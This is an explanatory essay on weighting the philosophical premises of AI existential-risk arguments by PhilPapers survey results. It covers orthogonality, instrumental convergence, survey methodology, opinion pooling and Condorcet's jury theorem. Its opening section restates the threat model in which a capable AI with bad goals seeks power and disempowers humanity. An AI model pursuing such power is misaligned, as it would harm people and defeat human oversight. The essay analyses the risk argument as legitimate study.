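# Philosophers' survey answers as weights on the philosophical premises of AI risk arguments

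## How philosophical positions enter arguments about AI risk

In the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020, professional philosophers answered short questions about long-standing disputes, such as whether morality is objective or whether the mind is physical. Some arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophes, including human extinction, depend on positions that philosophers dispute. A few writers on AI have used the survey results to help decide how strongly to believe these arguments.

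### The argument in outline

The case for catastrophic risk comes in many versions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, laid it out in six premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, took over the same six in order to criticise the reasoning, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tells a shorter version in prose. Merged where they overlap, they come to roughly this:

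1. People will be able to build AI systems that are very capable and that pursue goals in the world, and will have strong incentives to do so.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so such a system may have bad ones.
3. Most goals, good or bad, give a system reasons to gain power.
4. People may fail to find and correct the bad goals before they put the system to use.
5. A very capable system that seeks power over people could succeed, and its success would be a catastrophe.

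A claim that the argument cannot do without, as it cannot do without any of these five, is an AI risk premise.

Premise 3 depends on the difference between a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, and a means to that goal. Tarsney borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine whose only goal is to fetch the coffee has a reason to stay in working order, because otherwise it cannot fetch the coffee. Money and information are also useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis.

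Premise 4 is largely an engineering question. The others are all partly philosophical, though the surveys do not always cover the relevant philosophy. Thorstad mainly disputes premise 3. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, showing that power would be useful to a machine does not show that the machine would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument requires. Tarsney still thinks that the convergence claim contains some truth, and that it predicts most about agents with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power. Neither PhilPapers survey includes a question on any of this. Thorstad also mentions philosophical opponents of premise 5, who deny that a future without humanity would be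 a catastrophe, for example because they think that good lives for people who would otherwise never exist do not make the world better.

The surveys bear mainly on premise 2, which rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, using "intelligence" in the narrow sense of skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On his view, a machine could have great skill of this kind and use it to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis is central enough that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made it one of only two premises when they condensed the case for AI risk. They then objected that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs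 general intelligence distinction*, replied that Bostrom's narrow sense is enough for both.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. In Tarsney's version, training a very intelligent system does not ensure that it cares about human welfare. Someone could accept this and still expect nearly all machines to have decent goals, if giving them such goals turned out to be easy. This is why the argument also needs premise 4.

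### Four positions

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are objectively true. Suppose everyone in a village thinks it is fine to cheat strangers. A moral realist can hold that all the villagers are wrong, much as they could all be wrong about the depth of the village well. Anti-realists deny that there is an objective moral fact for the villagers to be wrong about.

Motivational internalism concerns the link between moral judgment and motivation. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and says, "I ought to hand this in." According to internalists, if she sincerely thinks so, she is thereby motivated at least somewhat to hand it in, even if she ends up keeping the cash. Externalists believe she could sincerely think so and have no motivation to hand it in.

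Together, the two make premise 2 look less safe. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, calls the result the "motivating belief objection". According to this objection, some true beliefs move whoever has them to act, and more intelligence brings more true beliefs. If there are moral facts to discover, a sufficiently intelligent machine will discover them and want to act on them, so a superintelligent sand-counter is impossible. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the disagreement to David Hume, for whom a being could have arbitrary values however rational it was, and Immanuel Kant, for whom a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, Chalmers expects an explosion of machine intelligence to bring a "morality explosion". He leans toward Hume, but says he cannot be certain.

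Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. You face a closed box and an open box containing $1,000, and you may take the closed box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The puzzle is whether you should take the $1,000 as well.

Causal decision theorists rank acts by what those acts cause. They would take the coin, because the envelope is already sealed and taking the coin makes the grandson a dollar richer whatever is inside. They take both of Newcomb's boxes for the same reason. Evidential decision theorists rank acts by the outcomes those acts are evidence for. They would leave the coin, because grandsons who leave it usually go home with $100 and those who take it usually go home with $1. They likewise take only one of Newcomb's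 boxes.

The connection with AI risk is looser here than for the other three positions, since none of the five premises mentions boxes or predictors. The link is to premise 3, which includes the idea that a capable machine will choose the best means to its goals. Tarsney makes this idea exact by assuming that the machine maximises expected utility (roughly, it picks the option whose possible results, weighted by their probabilities, are best by its own standards), and he calls this a substantive assumption. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in that calculation. The disagreement may matter more for programs than for people, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance and see what it will do.

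Physicalism is the view that the mind is wholly physical. When coffee wakes you up, a physicalist thinks a complete account of what the caffeine did to your body and brain leaves nothing out, whereas a non-physicalist thinks the feeling of being awake is something beyond the chemistry. The position bears on premise 1, which concerns whether very capable machines are possible. Chalmers argues that they are, because the brain is a machine, people will one day be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would be an AI. Someone could resist this argument by holding that something non-physical steers the brain and that no engineer could reproduce it. But Chalmers accepts the argument even though he is a dualist about consciousness, meaning he thinks consciousness involves something beyond the physical facts. A much stronger dualism would block the argument, but he sees little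 evidence for it.

### From a share of answers to a weight

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is somewhat more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. Carlsmith assigned a credence to each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. If all six credences were 0.6 (an invented figure, not his), the result would be a little under 0.05, and halving any one of them would halve it. Calculating an overall probability this way requires a credence for every premise, including the philosophical ones.

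The surveys seem to offer one, by an inference with four steps:

1. A certain share of philosophers hold a position.
2. That share becomes the reader's credence in the position.
3. A bridge claim links the position to an AI risk premise.
4. The premise receives the weight that follows.

The philosophical positions themselves are not about machines, so an argument about AI risk needs a bridge claim to connect them to AI, such as "if moral realism and internalism are true, capable machines will be moral".

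Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports from the 2020 survey that about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accept or lean towards moral realism, and about 41% accept or lean towards internalism. Dung cites these shares only to show that the positions are popular enough to deserve an answer, but they could also be used as weights. Multiplying them gives about 27% who would hold both positions. If that share is treated as a credence of 0.27, the bridge claim implies a 27% chance that capable machines will be moral, which leaves 0.73 for premise 2. An author on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, applied a similar bridge claim to the 2009 answers and concluded that two thirds of philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis.

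The calculation can go wrong in four separate ways. First, 27% is probably higher than the share of metaethicists who hold both views. Multiplying assumes that the two answers are independent, but Dung thinks moral realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists.

Even if a survey correctly measures the share of philosophers who accept moral realism, that share need not equal the credence moral realism deserves. Similarly, if six out of ten doctors think a patient has pneumonia, the chance that they are right could be far higher or lower than 60%, depending on how good they are at spotting pneumonia and whether they all relied on the same blurred X-ray.

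Dung argues that this bridge claim is false even if the strongest form of internalism is true. On his reading, internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine called killing wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would deny that it had sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not change what the machine did. Bostrom had made a related point in 2012, that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

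Even if the bridge holds, 0.73 is an upper bound rather than an estimate, because machines might turn out moral for a reason unrelated to either position. Dung discusses one such reason, the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that a mind learns to respond to evidence and to moral considerations together, which would make it hard to build a very capable machine that doesn't respond to moral considerations.

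The method can fail in many ways, but it is attractive partly because the alternative is so laborious. Few readers of an argument about AI can settle for themselves whether moral realism is true, and people who write about AI for a living sometimes decline to try. Armstrong, in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, says that the orthogonality thesis is plainly related to arguments about moral realism, but he leaves that literature alone, in part because it is contentious. Modesty is another reason. Carl Shulman, in the LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, says that he would take one box himself. He had noticed that this was a minority view among philosophers with an opinion, and that by the usual rules of thumb about expert opinion he should re-examine it.

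The surveys also seem neutral on AI risk. The philosophers were answering questions about morality and the mind, and had no obvious reason to tilt their answers towards either side of the AI debate. A reader who fears AI, or is tired of hearing about it, may favour whichever metaethics suits that feeling.

That neutrality arises because neither survey asked about AI risk. In the discussion document *PhilPapers Survey 2020*, Bourget and Chalmers (2020) list the questions they asked in both years, along with many they considered and dropped. The dropped questions include whether human-level AI is possible, whether causal or evidential decision theory is correct, and whether motivating action requires a desire. Hume thought it does, and Bostrom counts Hume's view as support for orthogonality. The 2020 list does include a question on whether any current or future AI systems are conscious, but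 a philosopher could answer it either way without taking a view on what goals such systems would have or how dangerous they would be.

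## What the 2009 and 2020 surveys measured

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran both surveys through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, to record which views professional philosophers hold. They did not claim that a view's popularity is evidence of its truth.

### Who answered

For the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 philosophy departments, and 931 (47.2%) completed it (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2014). Eighty-nine of the departments awarded PhDs, were in English-speaking countries and scored at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of philosophy departments. Bourget and Chalmers added ten others, seven of them in continental Europe, that they considered comparably strong in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities. Sixty-two of the 99 departments were in the United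 States and 18 in the United Kingdom. Anyone else could take the survey online, and more than 2,000 people did, but the headline percentages come from the 931 faculty members.

The 2020 survey covered a much broader group. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. In six English-speaking countries, they invited the regular faculty of every philosophy department they knew of that offered a bachelor's degree and had at least four members. Elsewhere, they invited philosophers who publish in English. Even so, 1,004 of the 1,785 respondents worked in the United States, and 1,430 placed themselves in the analytic tradition. Philosophers from other traditions often complained that the questions alienated them. Bourget and Chalmers accept this criticism as reasonable in *Editors' thoughts*.

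The 2009 survey had 30 questions, and the 2020 survey kept all 30 and added 70. Every respondent in 2020 answered 40 main questions, which included the original 30, plus at least 10 of the other 60.

### What counted as an answer

The questions on the four positions relevant to AI risk were among the original 30, and they were very short:

- Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?
- Moral motivation: internalism or externalism?
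- Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?
- Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?

Bourget and Chalmers deliberately gave respondents bare labels without definitions, because longer descriptions would have introduced their own ambiguities and because people would use the labels to report the results anyway. But this means two philosophers can choose the same answer and mean different things by it. One internalist may think that a sincere moral judgment always brings at least a faint motivation, and another that it brings a motivation strong enough to overcome laziness and greed. The question about Newcomb's problem mentions neither a predictor nor any money, so only people who already knew the puzzle could answer it.

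Respondents could "accept" a view or "lean toward" it. The headline percentages add the two together, so they don't show how firmly people hold their views. In 2009, 34.6% accepted physicalism and 21.9% leaned toward it. Most of internalism's supporters only leaned toward it, with 12.9% accepting it and 22.0% leaning. PhilPapers also publishes weighted scores, in which accepting a view counts for 100, leaning toward it for 75, a neutral answer for 50, leaning toward a rival view for 25 and rejecting the view for 0.

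Respondents who didn't pick a side could accept both options, reject both, or favour an intermediate or alternative view. They could also call the question too unclear, deny that it had a factual answer, say they were undecided or not familiar enough with the issue, or skip it. The 2009 tables put all of these answers under "other", so that category includes both people who know a problem well but remain undecided and people who know little about it. On Newcomb's problem, 47.4% of the 2009 answers were "other". Of all respondents, 23.5% said they were not familiar enough with the problem and 13.3% were undecided. On moral motivation, 14.8% were not familiar enough with the issue, compared with 2.5% on moral realism.

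The 2020 survey made it easier to endorse more than one answer. Suppose a philosopher thinks that some kinds of moral judgment motivate by themselves and others do not, and so leans toward both internalism and externalism. The "inclusive" percentages count her under both views, and the "exclusive" percentages count her under neither. The two figures differ by less than one percentage point for moral realism, physicalism and Newcomb's problem. The gap is larger for internalism, which falls from 41.0% to 38.1% on the exclusive count, and for externalism, which falls from 39.3% to 36.6%.

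### The results

The table below gives three sets of results, in percent. The first, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, covers everyone who completed the 2020 survey, except those who skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it. These figures are inclusive, so someone who endorsed both views counts under each and also under "other", and the totals slightly exceed 100. The second set is from 2009. The third is from 100 departments that the organisers chose in 2020 to resemble the 2009 ones. In those 100 departments, 648 of 2,407 philosophers (27%) completed the 2020 survey.

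| Answer | 2020, all respondents | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1 | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Other | 12.7 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| Internalism | 41.0 | 34.9 | 29.6 |
| Externalism | 39.3 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Other | 25.3 | 35.3 | 37.2 |
| Two boxes | 39.0 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| One box | 31.2 | 21.3 | 20.1 |
| Other | 30.8 | 47.4 | 48.7 |
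| Physicalism | 51.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Non-physicalism | 32.1 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| Other | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.8 |

In comparable departments, support for physicalism rose by about one point between 2009 and 2020, support for two-boxing hardly changed, and support for internalism fell. Comparing the 2009 figures with those for all 2020 respondents gives the wrong trends, with an apparent drop of almost five points for physicalism, a rise from 31.4% to 39.0% for two-boxing, and a rise for internalism.

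Part of the reason is that different kinds of philosophers answered. Theists, for example, tend to reject physicalism, and they are more common in the broad 2020 group than in the leading departments. The 2020 figures for all respondents also count people who endorsed several answers. They leave out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue, whereas the 2009 figures count them as "other". The figures for comparable departments follow the 2009 rules on both points.

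Excluding respondents changes the percentages most for Newcomb's problem. In 2020, 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped it or were not familiar enough with it, which left 1,071. Of these, 418 favoured taking two boxes, which is 39.0% of the 1,071 and 23.4% of all 1,785. Also excluding the undecided and everyone else who favoured neither option raises the share to 55.6%. The next table gives the same three percentages for each of the four positions.

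| Position (2020, all respondents) | Share of everyone | Share of those familiar with the issue | Share of those who favoured an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 59.8 | 62.1 | 70.4 |
| Internalism | 32.8 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| Two boxes | 23.4 | 39.0 | 55.6 |
| Physicalism | 50.4 | 51.9 | 61.8 |

A writer could accurately report either that fewer than a quarter of philosophers are two-boxers on Newcomb's problem or that most philosophers with a view on it are. Leaving out people who don't know the problem is reasonable, since they have expressed no opinion about it, but leaving out the undecided is harder to justify. On moral motivation, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* record that 11.7% of those familiar with the issue were agnostic or undecided and 6.3% found the question too unclear to answer. The figure of 51.0% for internalism leaves these people out, even though they knew the debate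 and neither side had persuaded them.

### Change between 2009 and 2020

The organisers measured change by "swing", which on a question with two options is half the change in the gap in support between the options. They preferred this to the plain change in a percentage because a rise in "other" answers can lower support for every option without any option gaining on the rest.

Internalism led externalism by 5.1 points in 2009, but externalism led by 3.6 points in comparable departments in 2020. The swing toward externalism, half the 8.7-point change in the gap, was about 4.4 points, one of the largest on any question. On the other three questions, opinion swung 2.7 points toward moral realism, 1.1 toward physicalism and 0.5 toward two-boxing.

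The 2020 results are too close to show that philosophers now favour externalism. It led by about 23 people out of 648 in the comparable departments, but among all 1,785 respondents internalism was slightly ahead, by 586 to 562. Internalism's lead in 2009 was also modest, at 325 people to 277 in PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*.

Philosophers who answered both surveys changed little. Most of their net shifts were under two points, and the largest was 5.9. On moral motivation they split evenly both times, with 34.7% on each side in 2009 and 32.6% in 2020. Some people may have switched sides in each direction, since net figures don't show this. But the figures suggest that externalism gained in comparable departments mainly because different people were answering. Some were new to those departments. Others may have been more willing to respond, since the response rate was 47% in 2009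 and only 27% in the comparable departments in 2020.

There appears to be no newer survey on this scale. As of November 2025, PhilPapers listed the 2020 survey as its most recent. Respondents completed it in October and November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The survey's age probably matters little for the four positions, on which people seem to change their minds slowly. It could matter more for the 2020 question about which beings are conscious. Of those who answered, 39.2% accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and 26.8% rejected it or leaned against it.

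### The people who did not answer

More than three quarters of the philosophers invited in 2020 did not complete the survey. If their views differ from those of the philosophers who did, the percentages represent the profession poorly.

The organisers could check whether the respondents were representative of those invited only for characteristics they could find out without the survey. They estimated each philosopher's field from publications and gender from first names, then compared the respondents with everyone invited. For philosophers working in metaphysics and epistemology, broadly understood, their share of the respondents was about one and a half times their share of those invited. The ratio was about three quarters for women and about half for specialists in particular traditions, such as continental or Asian philosophy.

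In 2020, the organisers gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. As a share of all respondents, this lowered moral realism from 59.8% to 57.7%, physicalism from 50.4% to 48.5% and two-boxing from 23.4% to 21.2%, and raised internalism from 32.8% to 33.8%. In 2009, correcting for gender and region changed every main result by less than one percentage point.

These small changes are only partly reassuring, because only measured differences can be corrected for. Moral realists may, for example, have been more willing than anti-realists to fill in a philosophy survey. If, for illustration, only half of the 5,900 people who did not complete the 2020 survey were moral realists, the share of moral realists among everyone invited would be about 52%, not 60%.

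The 60 additional questions in 2020 have a further problem. About half of the respondents chose to answer all 100 questions, and this group was slightly more likely than the rest to be male and analytic. One of the 60 asked for the best theory of consciousness, and the most popular answer, at 33.0%, was functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. The organisers could check the group's influence by looking only at people who had a question among their compulsory 50. As a share of everyone who saw the question, support for functionalism was 29.2% overall and 30.9% in the compulsory group, so those who chose to answer everything made little difference to this result.

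### The order of the questions

Each respondent saw the questions in a random order, so the organisers could test whether one question influenced the answers to another. They expected this with two well-known cases. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

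Philosophers' answers depended on which case they saw first. Among those who said not to push the man, 83.6% would switch the trolley if they had seen the trolley case first, but only 67.1% if they had seen the footbridge case first. Perhaps the second group wanted to be consistent, having just refused to sacrifice one person for five.

The organisers then compared every question with every other, making 9,900 comparisons, and found one more effect that was hard to attribute to chance. It concerned cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false. Excluding "other" answers, 80% endorsed cognitivism when that question came before one about whether concepts are innate or learned, and 61% when it came after. Nobody had predicted this, and the two questions have no obvious connection. The result would remain statistically significant after the usual correction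 for so many comparisons, but it could still be a fluke, and the organisers left the matter open.

If the effect is real, it could distort the moral realism figure, because respondents who accept cognitivism also tend to accept moral realism. But no comparison involving the four questions in the tables above showed a similarly strong effect. The question order also varied randomly between respondents, so an order effect would not push everyone's answers in the same direction.

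### What philosophers thought their colleagues believed

In 2009 the organisers also ran a "metasurvey", in which philosophers guessed how the faculty of the 99 departments would answer each question. The participants included 216 of those faculty members. Bourget and Chalmers left out the "other" answers, because participants badly underestimated how many there would be, and compared the guesses with the actual split among the remaining answers. The average guess was wrong by about 15 percentage points. On a question with two options, an error of that size would mean guessing an even split when the actual split was 65 to 35.

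| Position (2009, "other" answers left out) | Average guess (%) | Actual share (%) | Average size of individual errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 52.9 | 67.0 | 17.4 |
| Internalism | 54.0 | 54.0 | 12.1 |
| Two boxes | 60.0 | 59.6 | 15.7 |
| Physicalism | 72.4 | 67.6 | 11.7 |

As a group, the guessers were almost exactly right about internalism and two-boxing, because the high guesses balanced the low ones. With moral realism, most of the errors underestimated support for realism. The guessers expected a nearly even split, but realists outnumbered anti-realists by two to one. Someone who asks a philosopher friend what most philosophers think about morality could easily get the same wrong impression, which is a good reason to consult a survey instead.

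On average, the guessers underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4, so they were not simply assuming that their colleagues agreed with them. The organisers did not repeat the exercise in 2020 because the results of the first survey were by then well known, as *PhilPapers Survey 2020* explains.

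## Turning shares of answers into a credence

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 586 philosophers accepted or leaned toward internalism about moral motivation, and 562 accepted or leaned toward externalism. The 586 were 41% of the respondents who knew the issue, but this does not mean that internalism has a 41% chance of being true.

Suppose 100 people look at a jar and judge whether it holds more than 500 beans, and each of them is right 70% of the time. If it does hold more than 500, about 70 of them will say so. Someone who hears that 70 people said "more" should be almost certain that they are right, because only about 30 would have said it if the jar held fewer. But if only one person looked and the other 99 repeated her answer, all 100 would agree and the probability that they are right would still be only 70%.

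At least four methods can turn the internalism answers into a credence. Depending on the method and its assumptions, that credence can be below 1% or above 99%.

### The raw share

Anyone who uses the share itself has to decide what to do with the "other" answers. Keeping them gives internalism 41%, and dropping them gives it 51% of the 1,148 answers that favoured one of the two views. (About 40 people endorsed both views, so the 1,148 answers came from slightly fewer people.)

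Externalism is the denial of internalism, so a reader's credences in the two should add up to 1. If the "other" answers are kept, the two views get 41% and 39%, which leaves a fifth of the reader's credence unassigned. A little of it could go to the possibility that the question has no true answer, but only about 24 respondents in the PhilPapers figures thought so. Another 167 were undecided, which doesn't give the reader a third theory of moral motivation to assign credence to.

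Dropping the "other" answers makes the two figures add up to 100%, but it assumes that the undecided would eventually split the way everyone else did. That may be true of people who have not thought about the question for long. If they have studied the arguments and found them evenly balanced, their answers are a reason for a credence near 50%. Dropping these answers makes little difference to internalism, which is already near 50%. But if a view had 300 supporters, 100 opponents and 1,000 people who found the arguments balanced, dropping the 1,000 would give it a credence of 75%.

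### Weighted scores

The weighted scores on the survey site take some account of how firmly people hold their views. If we read them as credences in internalism, they range from 0 for a philosopher who accepts externalism to 1 for one who accepts internalism, with 0.75 for one who leans toward internalism.

PhilPapers gives scores for this question only for the 100 departments comparable to those of 2009. In 2020, internalism scored 36.9 and externalism 40.7. These add up to 77.6 rather than 100, apparently because people who skipped the question or did not know the issue count as zero for both views. Rescaled to add up to 100, the scores become 47.5 and 52.5.

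Among all respondents, internalism's score depends on how many people on each side only leaned toward their view. If the two sides were equally firm, the score would be 50 or 51. If every internalist accepted their view and every externalist only leaned toward theirs, it would be about 61, and in the opposite case about 41.

The numbers on the scale are also a convention. "Lean toward" could mean 55% confident to one philosopher and 90% to another, and few people who accept a philosophical view are certain of it. Most internalists in 2009 only leaned toward the view, and internalists' average credence on this scale was 0.84. If accepting a view meant 0.9 and leaning meant 0.6, the average would be 0.71. Neutral answers are even harder to translate, because a philosopher who finds the question too unclear to answer gets a 0.5, as if she had understood both views and found them equally likely.

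### Averaging credences

Asking philosophers for their credences directly and then combining them would be better. Combining credences is called opinion pooling, and it has two common rules. Linear pooling averages the credences. Logarithmic pooling converts each credence into odds (the probability for divided by the probability against, so 0.9 becomes 9 to 1), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back. The logarithmic rule gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. If three people have credences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.99, the linear rule gives 0.73 and the logarithmic rule gives 0.86.

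The survey did not ask for credences, so anyone using either rule must invent them, and the same answers are compatible with very different results. Suppose the internalists are more confident in their view than the externalists are in theirs, so that the 586 internalists have a credence of 0.9 in internalism and the 562 externalists have a credence of 0.4. Linear pooling then gives 66% and logarithmic pooling 72%. If the externalists are the more confident group, with a credence of 0.1 in internalism against the internalists' 0.6, linear pooling gives 36% and logarithmic pooling 30%.

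The logarithmic rule also does not work with the survey site's scale, on which accepting a view means being certain of it. A single certain philosopher would make the whole group certain, and two philosophers certain of opposite views would leave the group's credence undefined.

Even with real credences, averaging can be a mistake. Suppose three mechanics are each 70% confident that a car's battery is dying. If they all read the same gauge, the owner should be about 70% confident too. But if each mechanic started at 50% and ran a separate, independent test, the three results together justify about 93% confidence. Averaging would still give 70%, because it ignores how independent evidence adds up.

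### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about this kind of accumulation in 1785. It concerns voters choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters make their mistakes independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that under these conditions a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

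The theorem predicts the vote from the truth, so a reader who wants to infer the truth from the survey's answers needs the reverse calculation. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, does this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose each philosopher has a 55% chance of being right. If internalism is true, the chance that a given philosopher favours it is 55%, and if it is false, the chance is 45%. Each internalist answer therefore multiplies the odds on internalism by 55/45, or about 1.22. Each externalist answer divides the odds by the same number. The 562 externalist answers cancel 562 of the internalist ones, and a lead of 24 is left. In general, where p is the probability that each voter is right:

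odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (p / (1 − p))^lead

If the reader started with even odds, multiplying those odds by 1.22 a total of 24 times gives about 124 to 1, a credence of over 99%. If each philosopher is right only 51% of the time, the odds come to 2.6 to 1, or 72%. At 49%, the credence falls to 28%. People dispute whether philosophers do better than chance on such questions. Leaving out the people who endorsed both views cuts the lead to 22 and changes the first two results only slightly, to 99% and 71%.

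The resulting credence also depends on the odds before the vote. Condorcet's formula assumed even odds, and List added them as a separate quantity. A reader who started with a 20% credence in internalism would end at 39% if philosophers are right 51% of the time, and at 97% if they are right 55% of the time.

Once the reliability and the starting odds are fixed, the credence depends on the size of the majority's lead in votes, not its share of them. List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously for guilt with a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493. The second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its lead is 14 and the first jury's is 12. Likewise, a vote of 586 to 562 counts for as much as a vote of 24 to 0.

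Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, find this hard to believe, for a reason that applies well to the survey. A close vote suggests that the question is hard and that the voters are not very reliable on it. If 1,148 independent philosophers were each right 55% of the time, the correct side should lead by about 115 votes, give or take 34 (one standard deviation). A lead of 24 would be strange at that reliability, but is what one would expect at 51%, where the typical lead is 23. The figure of over 99% therefore depends on a reliability of 55%, which the vote makes implausible.

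Their remedy is to treat the reliability as unknown. They first give every value between 50% and 100% the same weight, then update the weights based on the vote. A 10–0 verdict then has a 99.95% probability of being right, while a 56–44 verdict has only an 88% probability, although its lead is 12 votes rather than 10. Their method gives about 76% for the internalism answers.

The calculation also assumes that philosophers are equally good at recognising internalism if it is true and externalism if it is true. List shows that without this assumption the total number of votes matters again. Suppose philosophers would be right 55% of the time if internalism were true but only 51% of the time if externalism were, perhaps because the best arguments for externalism are harder to follow. Then 55% of the answers should favour internalism if it is true, and 49% if it is false. The actual figure of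 51% is closer to 49% than to 55%, so the internalist majority becomes evidence against internalism. A credence in internalism that starts at 50% falls to about 7%.

The method also gives conflicting results for different groups of respondents in the survey. In the 100 comparable departments, externalism led internalism by about 23 people. If respondents are independent and each is right 55% of the time, that lead gives internalism a credence of 1%, while the answers of all respondents give it over 99%. Philosophers in leading departments may be more or less reliable than the rest, but something is wrong with a method that can give near certainty in either answer depending on which departments one counts.

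The theorem also needs a single question with a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not require moral realism, since even a standard constructed by a society could make answers correct or incorrect. Ambiguity is the more serious worry, because respondents who understood the undefined label "internalism" differently were answering different questions.

### When philosophers make the same mistakes

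Independence is the theorem's hardest assumption to defend. People can fill in a survey without consulting each other and still make the same mistakes. Most philosophers who know the debate about moral motivation have read many of the same articles and considered the same example of the amoralist, a person who judges that an act is wrong and does not care, so if that example is misleading, it misleads many of them in the same way.

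According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a huge group that relies on shared evidence can do no better than that evidence allows. If the published arguments about moral motivation have a 60% chance of pointing the right way and a 40% chance of misleading most of their readers, a majority of a million readers would still have only about a 60% chance of being right.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews several mathematical models of dependent voters. In a 1989 model by Philip Boland and colleagues, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Krishna Ladha's 1992 model uses the correlation between voters, which is 0 if one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely and 1 if everyone is always right or wrong together. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates an opinion leader's influence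 into correlations. In the simplest case, where the leader is exactly as reliable as everyone else, the correlation is the square of the probability of copying. A correlation of 0.05 therefore corresponds to philosophers who copy the leader about 22% of the time.

A standard correction from survey statistics, which Leslie Kish published in 1965, converts correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply it to teams of AI agents, but the formula is the same for people. With n answers and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the equivalent number is:

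n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For 1,148 answers and a correlation of 0.05, the formula divides 1,148 by about 58, giving the equivalent of about 20 independent philosophers. More respondents would hardly help, since the number cannot exceed 20 at this correlation.

Dividing the lead of 24 by the same 58 reduces it to less than half a vote. If each philosopher is right 55% of the time, this lowers the credence in internalism from over 99% to 52%. The table shows the credence under other assumptions, always starting from even odds and using the same 586 and 562 answers.

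| Chance that each philosopher is right | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.001 | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 72% | 61% | 52% | 50% |
| 55% | 99% | 90% | 60% | 52% |
| 60% | over 99% | 99% | 69% | 54% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice between any two philosophers, would remove most of the effect of the vote. The 0.05 figure is only an illustration. Measuring the real correlation would require knowing how often philosophers are wrong together, which would take many philosophical questions with known answers.

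In the table, a correlation of 0 gives Condorcet's method, in which each philosopher's answer adds its full weight to the logarithm of the odds. At a correlation of 1, the correction divides the total by 1,148, which is the same as averaging. A reader who averages credences therefore treats philosophers as if they all had the same evidence, like the mechanics with one gauge.

Dividing the lead this way is an approximation. Kish's formula corrects for how much an average varies between samples, and it works well here if many small shared influences make the lead more variable without changing the overall pattern. But the correlation alone does not determine the pattern. Braha and de Aguiar cite work by Serguei Kaniovski showing that groups with the same individual reliability and correlation can differ greatly in how often their majorities are right.

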